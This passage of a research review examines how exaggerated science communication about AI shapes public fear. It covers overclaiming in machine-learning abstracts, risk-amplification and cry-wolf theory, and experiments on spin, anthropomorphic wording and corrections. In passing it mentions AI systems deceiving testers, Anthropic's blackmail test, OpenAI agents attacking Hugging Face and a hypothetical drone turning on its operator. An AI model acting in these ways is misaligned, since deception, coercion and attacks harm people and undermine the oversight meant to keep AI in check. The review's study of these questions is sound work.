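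*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) tested how well models can judge whether two texts describe the same finding, with separate results for computer science. The best models' scores had a correlation of about 0.75 with the reference ratings for news and for tweets. Such a model could help a researcher find the sentence in a news story that corresponds to a sentence in an AI paper, but it wouldn't show which sentence makes the stronger claim.

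### Does this carry over to machine learning?

No one appears to have published a study that matches a large sample of AI papers with their announcements and news stories, as the Cardiff group did for health. Research on exaggeration in AI, including work from 2025 and 2026, has mostly been limited to the papers themselves.

The largest such study points to an exaggeration that makes AI look weaker than it is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Those models were often not the best available, and typically trailed the best by about 1.3 times the difference in capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which the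 same company released nine months apart. In their invented example, researchers test a small, cheap model without tools, the abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. Each step is a small generalisation, much like those in health news.

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted sensational words in the abstracts of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, a faster rise than in papers outside machine learning. The counts don't show whether the results justified the words, and some results from that period were remarkable.

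*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examines how well leaderboard results support claims of "state-of-the-art" performance. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of abstracts make this claim, usually because the new model has the best average score on a set of tests. Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards and checked whether the leader's margin was more than tiny relative to the variation between tests, whether it won on more than 60% of them, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these checks. First place can therefore mean little, though Oh checked leaderboards rather than the wording of individual papers.

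James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, came closest to the approach of Yavchitz and colleagues. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers and had eight language models score how far each claim went beyond the evidence in the same paper. As an illustration, they reworded one claim several ways while keeping the evidence the same. The version with "formally prove" scored 0.85 out of 1 for overstatement, and the one with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Two specialists rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the models'. The researchers aimed to build a detector and don't report what share of the papers overstate their evidence.

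*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviewed 62 papers from 2019 that used machine learning to predict the course of cancer, and found at least one overly strong or leading word in 56% of them.

Whether announcements pass exaggeration on to AI news is therefore open to argument. The main reason to think they do is that AI journalists depend on announcements at least as much as health journalists do. Nielsen cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in the coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US newspapers took a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Google's post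 on its interlingua also fits the health findings on caveats, since both the post and most of the news coverage left out the exception.

A count like Sumner and colleagues' would mean less for AI, because the papers it used as a baseline would be less reliable. The health papers had passed peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal accepts it. Many machine learning papers appear online without it, and companies often publish both the research and the announcement themselves. If the same people overstate a result in both, comparing the two texts won't reveal it. The Cardiff researchers suspected that journals exaggerate less than universities because they compete less with one another. If that is right, AI companies, which compete fiercely, should exaggerate more. However, Yavchitz and colleagues found no more spin in releases about commercially funded trials than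 in releases about other trials, though with only 70 releases they could have missed a moderate difference.

Machine learning research also often reaches the news by a different route. The Cardiff researchers started from press releases and searched the national press for stories about them. That method would have missed the drone story, which began with a talk, and the Moltbook stories, which spread through screenshots. It would have caught the first reports on Facebook's chatbots but might have missed the small websites where the shutdown story grew. Facebook's announcement did not mention a shutdown, so better wording there would probably not have prevented the story.

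The health scales would also need replacing. They mainly test whether a correlation has been reported as a cause, a mistake that is less common in AI coverage because AI researchers mostly run experiments. AI stories more often add motives, general abilities or events that didn't happen. A coding scheme for these additions would need rules for when a word like "learned" or "decided" counts as exaggeration, and the low agreement among Wührl and colleagues' annotators suggests that this would be hard.

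Chatbots can also exaggerate scientific claims. Asking them to be accurate made them overgeneralise more in the comparison of their summaries with the original research, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. The Cardiff studies ended before readers and journalists had such tools, so health researchers would now face this problem too.

A good study of AI news would probably need two parts. The first could follow every announcement from a group of companies and universities for a year, including those that got no coverage, to measure how often announcements exaggerate and whether the news repeats the exaggeration. The second could trace a random sample of AI news stories back to their sources to measure how much exaggeration doesn't come from announcements. Tracing the stories would be laborious because popular articles very rarely link to the original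 paper, as Wright and Augenstein found with health news.

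## How exaggerated stories could raise or lower fear of AI

Many people agree that the press exaggerates AI stories, but they make four different predictions about the effect on readers. Vivid stories may frighten people. Debunked stories may make people ignore true warnings. Stories about powerful machines may advertise the companies that build them. And if most coverage is promotional, it may make AI look safer overall than it is. More than one of these predictions could be true, since they concern different stories and different risks.

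### Vivid stories and fear

The main theory behind the first prediction comes from research on nuclear power and toxic waste. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

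In one model, information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, public agencies, the news media and groups of friends. Each station drops some of what it receives, strengthens or weakens the rest, and adds its own interpretation. People then act on what they hear, and the effects of their actions start the process again. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of one contaminated cheese, worldwide consumption of that cheese fell by over 25%, and French producers suffered too.

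Kasperson and colleagues listed four features of information that can amplify a risk:

- Volume. Heavy coverage draws attention to one hazard and away from others, whatever the stories say. This is agenda-setting.
- Dispute. When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
- Drama. A dramatic event is easier to remember and imagine, and people tend to think an event likely if they can easily imagine it.
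- Symbols. Nuclear energy brings mushroom clouds to mind, and AI brings *The Terminator*.

They also argued that people react to what an event seems to mean for the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause a lot if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. This fits the story of Facebook's chatbots well, since nobody was harmed even in the false version.

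Frightening stories also attract readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites a Guardian writer who said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios. But a large readership doesn't show that anyone became more afraid, since people also enjoy horror films.

The step from attention to fear is the weak point of this prediction. Kasperson and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to the amount of news coverage. That is a correlation, and dramatic deaths might stick in people's minds without much coverage. The model also allows the opposite outcome, in which society plays down a serious hazard such as smoking or indoor radon. A theory that can explain either result after the fact is hard to refute, and Kasperson and colleagues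 called their framework "fledgling".

An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, used data on 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shaped their impacts. Those events were real, so the test doesn't show what happens when a story is false. An experiment that Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe is closer to the spread of the chatbot story. People passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as they retold it.

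### Crying wolf

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make a forceful version of the cry-wolf argument about AI. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, people have learned not to take it seriously. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They fear the same thing is already happening with AI systems that deceive their testers in small, unimpressive ways.

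Weather forecasters have also worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. The evidence is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people where false alarms were more common, with expected deaths 12% to 29% higher for each rise of one standard deviation in the local share of false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, finds that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents had little idea what the share was, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter.

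The study of deaths measures the most important outcome, while the surveys depend on what people remember and report about themselves. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways the study of deaths did not account for.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. A decision aid sometimes recommended salt on nights when the roads didn't freeze. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave a probability of freezing.

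False alarms seem to do less damage when people can see that the warning was reasonable. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) draws this conclusion from research on hazards generally. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives the example of a 1976–77 evacuation in the Caribbean, which people later considered justified although the volcano did not erupt as feared. Exaggerated AI stories therefore look more damaging than false tornado warnings. Readers who learn that Facebook never shut down its chatbots find no good reason for the alarm, whereas people can still respect a forecaster if a tornado formed but missed their town.

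But a weather service issues both the false warnings and the true ones, while a false story about AI may come from a tabloid and a true warning from a safety researcher. The cry-wolf prediction therefore applies to AI only if distrust of the tabloid spreads to the researcher. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports that false results on a page did not reduce people's trust in the accurate ones, but a general warning about unreliable sources did. General warnings about the press may therefore reduce trust in true warnings about AI more than false stories do.

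Even people who have had many false alarms may delay responding to the next one rather than dismiss it. Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, an American town whose emergency siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake. She said she would probably feel panic at the next alarm but wait to find out whether it was real.

Exaggeration could also discourage people from giving warnings. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. Yet when someone accurately warns of a 10% risk, the event usually doesn't happen. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* calculates that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, preventing one loss is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. A commenter replied that the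 neighbours who respond may have less to lose than the shepherd, so they would sensibly stop coming much earlier.

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism of a technology that "both needs and feeds" the hype about it. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that is supposed to detect people's feelings. Critics who focus on its most frightening uses can reinforce the makers' claim that it works, while harms in areas such as hiring get less attention. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners shifted attention to harms people were already suffering.

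Others apply the argument to AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of drawing attention away from present harm by claiming that their tools could one day end civilisation. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) write in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* that the excitement over Moltbook, a social network for bots, was either a collective illusion or "a cynical boosting of the technology".

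Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts how Americans talk about AI by how good or bad they make it look, how well they say it works and how fast they expect things to change.

| Narrative | Effects of AI | How well AI works | Pace of change | Mistakes Morris expects it to encourage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype | Very good | Very well | Fast | Trusting today's systems too much and seeing little need for rules |
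| Doom | Very bad | Very well | Fast | Overestimating the chance of catastrophe, but perhaps also trusting AI too much |
| Denial | Very bad | Badly | Slow | Ignoring a useful technology |
| Normalcy | Neutral to good | Moderately | Slow | Preparing too late |

Hype and doom differ only over whether AI's effects are good or bad. A story about a program that plots its escape also makes the program seem clever. A reader might forget the danger, or think it far off, but remember the cleverness when deciding whether to let a chatbot handle a legal problem. Morris's labels are open to dispute, however, because calling the belief in catastrophe an overestimate assumes that catastrophe is very unlikely, and people who warn of it deny this.

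Whether fear sells AI is much less clear. AlgorithmWatch points out that the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and presents AI companies' emphasis on danger as a new trick. This comparison suggests that most industries expect fear to be bad for business. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, complains in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that exaggerated fears of AI cause real harm. Critics therefore disagree about whether frightening stories hold AI back or help sell it.

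A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Muldowney and colleagues are probably right that Moltbook's bots were imitating Reddit, but imitation does not explain why the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

The claim about attention is also uncertain because it assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for discrimination or fraud. Morris shares the concern about attention but cites evidence that stories of doom raise fear of extinction without lowering concern about other risks. The objection may be fairer when applied to researchers, whose time is limited. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has criticised academics for studying the latest hyped technologies instead of those that already harm people.

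### Promotional coverage

The fourth prediction is that a few stories about rogue machines may matter little if most people learn about AI from stories about new products. Nielsen bases his view that most AI coverage is positive partly on a review of 30 studies. He also cites Canadian researchers who found that the press covered AI more as business than as science. Kasperson and colleagues' account of risks that society plays down supports the prediction. One such risk is indoor radon, which kills people without producing dramatic news.

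Favourable coverage may not be reassuring, however. The British coverage that Nielsen describes presented AI as technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem", which may appeal to investors but make accountants fear for their jobs. One frightening story may also outweigh many cheerful ones. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Most of the studies Nielsen describes are older than the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT.

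### What a headline should do to a belief

The effect of exaggerated stories on fear of AI depends largely on what readers know about the press. Suppose a reader keeps hearing claims that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, and thinks each has a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that true claims produce an alarming headline 80% of the time. How much a headline should change the reader's mind then depends on how often false claims produce the same headline.

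Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Of the true claims, 80 lead to headlines. The chance that a headline is true is the number of true headlines divided by the number of all headlines.

| False claims that get a headline | True headlines | False headlines | Chance the event is real, given a headline | Chance it is real, given no headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80 | 18 | 82% | 2% |
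| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, journalists check claims carefully, so a headline is strong evidence and its absence is reassuring. In the last row, they print true and false claims equally often, so readers learn nothing from whether a headline appears. Exaggeration therefore also takes away the reassurance readers could have drawn from not seeing a headline.

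In the middle row, 69% of the headlines are false, close to the figure for tornado warnings. A headline still triples the chance that the event is real, so a source that is usually wrong can be worth listening to.

The prediction that vivid stories raise fear fits a reader who trusts the press too much. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones make headlines. A reader who sees the headline should be 31% sure of the claim, but one who assumes that only 2% of false claims make headlines will be 82% sure. The prediction that repeated false alarms lower fear fits a reader who has learned that false claims make headlines as often as true ones, and so stays at 10%. That estimate is right for each story, but headlines will no longer warn this reader when a real event comes.

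The reader's belief would fall below 10% only if they thought false claims were more likely than true ones to produce the headline. This could be right for some wording, such as "secret language", which may be more common in false stories than in true ones. But even if 95% of false claims produced the headline, the reader's belief would drop only to about 9%.

The calculation leaves out agenda-setting, because heavy coverage can make AI seem more important without changing how likely anyone thinks a particular event is. It also leaves out the advertising argument, which concerns readers' beliefs about how capable AI is.

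### Disbelieving a story and disbelieving the risk

The 10% in this example is the chance that one reported event happened, not the chance that AI systems will ever escape human control. Readers usually learn little about the second chance from finding out that a story is false. When Colonel Hamilton admitted that no simulated drone had attacked its operator, readers learned that the test had not taken place, but not whether a badly designed score could lead a drone to do this. Readers who had become more worried because of the story should have returned to their earlier level of worry without dropping below it.

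There are two exceptions. First, some readers' general worry may rest largely on exaggerated stories like this one. If they learn that the chatbot shutdown, the drone and several Moltbook screenshots were all false, they should become less worried. Second, if someone predicts that AI agents will soon start conspiring, years of false reports and no true ones would count somewhat against the prediction. That argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now, after the attack on Hugging Face.

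Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will conclude from an early false alarm that the danger isn't real. The arithmetic shows that this would be a mistake, but not how many people make it.

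## Experiments that show people news and measure what they believe

To isolate the effect of exaggeration, researchers need to give some people an exaggerated story and others an accurate story about the same result, then compare what the two groups believe. Medical researchers have done this, but researchers who study beliefs about AI have mostly compared an alarming text with a cheerful one or with no text. Those experiments test whether reading about a danger makes people worry. They don't isolate the effect of exaggeration, because an accurate warning might worry people just as much.

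### Health news with and without spin

The best example is Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. They collected 30 real news stories that made drug research sound more promising than it was. Ten covered laboratory or animal studies, ten covered early non-randomised trials in people, and ten covered later randomised trials. The researchers then made a second version of each story by deleting the spin according to written rules. They changed every headline, cut loaded wording from 29 stories, and cut or altered quotations from investigators and other experts in 18. In both versions they replaced the drug's name with an invented one and removed the news outlet's name.

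The readers were 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and their carers. Each read one version of one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

| Research the story covered | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (range of uncertainty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
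| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large effects, between 0.7 and 0.9 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. But besides removing exaggeration, the researchers added a caution to any story that lacked one. For animal studies, the caution said that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for use in patients. That fact should lower anyone's rating, and an ordinary accurate story might not include it. The experiment therefore compares spun stories with unusually careful ones.

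The readers were also far from typical. The researchers emailed 80,763 people, but only 1,124 logged on, and most of those who took part were women over 50. They answered right after reading, and the researchers did not check whether a story changed what they did about their own treatment.

Spin seems to sway specialists less. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment only 0.71 points higher, and the true difference could be close to zero. Boutron and her colleagues suggest this is because specialists have more practice reading research, and because abstracts contain less spin and more numbers than news stories.

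An exaggerated AI story would probably change general beliefs about AI less than these health stories changed beliefs about a drug. Everything readers knew about a drug with an invented name came from the story, whereas most people already have some opinion about AI. A false report of a chatbot shutdown could easily convince readers that the shutdown happened but hardly change how likely they think people are to lose control of AI.

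### Alarming and cheerful texts about AI

The largest AI experiments test the complaint that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject rather than style.

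Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits separately. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who had read about catastrophe and people who had read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain after correcting for the number of tests.

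| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophes, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

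Reading about catastrophe made people a little more convinced that AI could cause one. It did not make them less convinced that AI could cause present harms, and in February it made them slightly more so. The only sign that it distracted people from present harms is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few differences are to be expected by chance. The evidence that fear of catastrophe rose is also a bit fragile, because the rise could have been chance on a ten-point version of the same question in June.

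The researchers also noticed that their capability question mixed up what AI could do with what it will do, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something. They therefore added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

In the paper's text, they fairly conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Their title is firmer, and so is the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which quotes Gilardi saying that people are "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. In a mild case of missing caveats, the release leaves out the drop in May and the finding that people expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

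The experiments also can't settle the wider argument about distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence that individuals are not simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. This fits the prediction that promotional coverage lowers concern, at least briefly and on one subject.

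*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* used a nationally representative survey to compare one-sentence descriptions of AI as "social progress" and as a "Pandora's box". Support for developing AI was 59% with the first and 55% with the second. Some people also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that an image from *The Terminator* makes a story more frightening, though most readers may already know the films well enough that the picture adds little.

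Campaigners have tested which messages about AI would mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Because it tested campaign messages, it provides little evidence of how people react to news, but it suggests that someone can find a story about runaway machines gripping without wanting to act on it.

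### Before-and-after studies of extinction warnings

The Existential Risk Observatory is a non-profit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public about it, so it has an interest in finding that such information works. In April 2023 it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real news items, with 50 people per item. The items came from CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time and Fox News, and Barten of the Observatory had co-written one of the two Time articles.

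Before and after seeing the news, people listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Afterwards, about 30% to 52% of each group added AI to their list or moved it up. The average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The biggest rise in the estimates followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for AI development to be shut down, and one of the smallest followed the article Barten co-wrote. In a similar study of 500 Americans and Dutch people in December 2022, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

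Neither study had a comparison group. People who are asked about extinction, read that AI could cause it, and are then asked the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see. The counting rule also treated any move up the list as increased awareness and any move down as no effect, so people who answered somewhat randomly would have added to the apparent success.

It is unknown how long the changes lasted, because the Observatory measured beliefs only in the same session, which it listed as a limitation. For the first study, it cited other research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it did not retest its own participants.

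It also suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because more than 80% of viewers or readers had some trust in CNN, CNBC, The Economist and Time, compared with under two thirds for Fox News. But the items differed in content as well as source. One of the Fox News items was a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI, which is a different message from Yudkowsky's.

Before reading anything, 6.9% of the Observatory's participants in 2022 and 12.3% in 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory reported this as 178% growth, but the correct figure is 78%.

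Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 96% agreed afterwards that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, so the 70% is weak evidence of what the public believes.

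Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The experts may have already heard the arguments. If so, an exaggerated news story might also have its largest effect on the people who know least, but this study didn't test that, because attendees heard a two-sided discussion and not a news story.

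### Describing AI as if it had a mind

Journalists who covered Google's and Facebook's research often wrote as though the programs had minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. They took published explanatory articles and made two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". They did the same with articles about recommendation systems, which suggest videos or products.

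The 718 participants each read seven or eight pages in one of the two versions. Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics such as loss of human control, the replacement of workers and the value of safety testing. The researchers compared the versions using Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if the wording matters than if it doesn't, or the reverse. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on the other.

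This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the wording of AI coverage while keeping the facts and claims the same. It covers only one part of exaggeration, though, since neither version invented an event and the articles were calm explanations to begin with. For language models on their own, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, so the wording could still have a modest effect on that belief.

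Another 97 people read a packet of warnings about catastrophe, which included Anthropic's account of the blackmail test. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and this packet had no comparison group, so the change in the questions could explain the change in the answers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed beliefs about loss of control, which much of it was about. Hou and colleagues used these texts as published and did not compare them with milder ones, so the results don't show whether any exaggeration in them mattered.

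Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found a clearer effect from a stronger treatment. The 470 American participants watched either no video or one of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how the models learn. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7.

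The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62, so even people who watched the companion video mostly doubted that chatbots have feelings. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. They found the same effect with 604 new participants nine months later.

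The companion video did not make people trust the models more. People who had seen the models presented as tools trusted their answers most (4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for companions). This is some evidence against the theory that a story about a scheming chatbot works as an advertisement. A reader may come to think the chatbot has more of a mind without relying on it more.

The two studies are compatible if readers respond to claims more than to vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' video presented the models as possible social partners with intentions, while Hou and colleagues changed only the words around the same facts. Chen and colleagues also asked mainly about minds, while Hou and colleagues asked mainly about consequences. "The AI was scared of being switched off" is a claim about a mind, and it would probably affect readers' beliefs more than "the AI decided". Nobody has directly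 measured whether it would also make people more afraid.

### Do corrections undo a false story?

Facebook's researchers and the Royal Aeronautical Society both published corrections within days of the worst headlines, but psychologists have good reason to doubt that such corrections fully work. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines the continued-influence effect as information that people first learned as true still affecting their memory, reasoning and decisions after they learn it is false.

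The standard experiment uses an invented news event, often a warehouse fire. Three groups read 10 to 15 short statements in order. For two of the groups, an early statement says that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire. One of these groups later reads that there were no such liquids, and the other never reads a correction. The third group never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

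The group that never heard the claim provides the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, that liquids come up in 60% of answers from people who saw the false claim without a correction, 30% from people who saw both, and 10% from people who never heard the claim. The correction has removed 30 of the 50 points that the claim added, leaving 20. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* reports that corrections usually reduce reliance on the false claim but often fail to bring it down to the baseline. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this remaining reliance persists even when people remember the correction and when experimenters warn them beforehand that misinformation tends to linger.

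*Did he or didn’t he?* describes mixed experimental results on whether a withdrawn accusation still harms someone's reputation. One possible explanation is that a false claim keeps influencing readers when it fits with everything else they know, especially when it explains why something happened.

No one appears to have tested the effect on an AI story. The Facebook story looks like a good candidate because its false claim, that the researchers panicked, explained why they had stopped two programs that had drifted away from English. Dhruv Batra's correction gave readers another reason, whereas The Independent's only withdrew the claim of panic. If the laboratory results carry over, Batra's should have worked better.

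Corrections outside the laboratory may also be less clear and credible than those in experiments. The drone story's denials came mostly from the officer and his employer, so a reader who stayed a little suspicious was not necessarily reasoning badly.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare an exaggerated report of an AI result with an accurate report of the same result and then measure beliefs about AI risk. The same appears to be true for reports of AI incidents. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) presents a survey of 960 Americans that uses scenarios based on publicly reported AI incidents. It measures how aware people are of such failures and whom they hold responsible for dealing with them, but it does not compare versions of a report.

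The missing experiment could borrow most of its design from Boutron and colleagues. Researchers would collect perhaps 20 real news stories about AI results for which the original paper or record is available. Some should exaggerate danger and others ability, since the two may push beliefs in opposite directions. The researchers would write an accurate version of each story by fixed rules, restoring any missing caveat and removing any cause or motive that the source does not support and any event that did not happen. They should keep the length and style the same and add no warnings that the source lacks, or they would repeat the main weakness of the health trials.

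Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read an exaggerated story, an accurate version of it, the exaggerated story followed by a correction, or a story unrelated to AI.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- |
| Exaggerated story and accurate story | The effect of the exaggeration |
| Accurate story and unrelated story | The effect of true news about AI |
| Corrected story and accurate story | What the exaggeration leaves behind after a correction |

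Existing experiments on AI news mostly measure something like the exaggerated story against the unrelated one, which adds the first two effects together.

Participants would answer questions only after reading, because asking beforehand would reveal the study's purpose. Separate questions should cover whether the reported event happened, how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, how worried the reader is about present harms such as fraud, and how much they would rely on a chatbot for something important. A story could change the first answer a great deal and the others hardly at all.

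A few weeks later, the researchers would ask the same questions again to see which effects had lasted. They would then show all participants the same true and alarming report, such as an account of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ask whether they believed it. If people who had read a corrected story believed the report less than people who had read the accurate one, that would directly support the cry-wolf prediction.

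The experiment would have to be large. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 21 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Boutron and colleagues planned for a d of 0.4, which needs about 130 people per group, plus some extra because many people would read the same story. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines raised belief by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with no headlines. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of around one point, so d was probably about 0.25. The difference in effect between an exaggerated warning and an accurate one is presumably smaller. If it is 0.1, each group needs 2,100 people, or 8,400 in all, plus extra to replace those who don't return for the second session. That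 is in the same range as the 10,800 people Hoes and Gilardi recruited, so cost alone does not explain why nobody has run this experiment.

The researchers would also have to tell participants at the end which stories were false. Because of the continued-influence effect, this may not fully undo the harm, which is a reason to use exaggerations that have already circulated widely instead of inventing new ones.

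## AI coverage and public opinion over time

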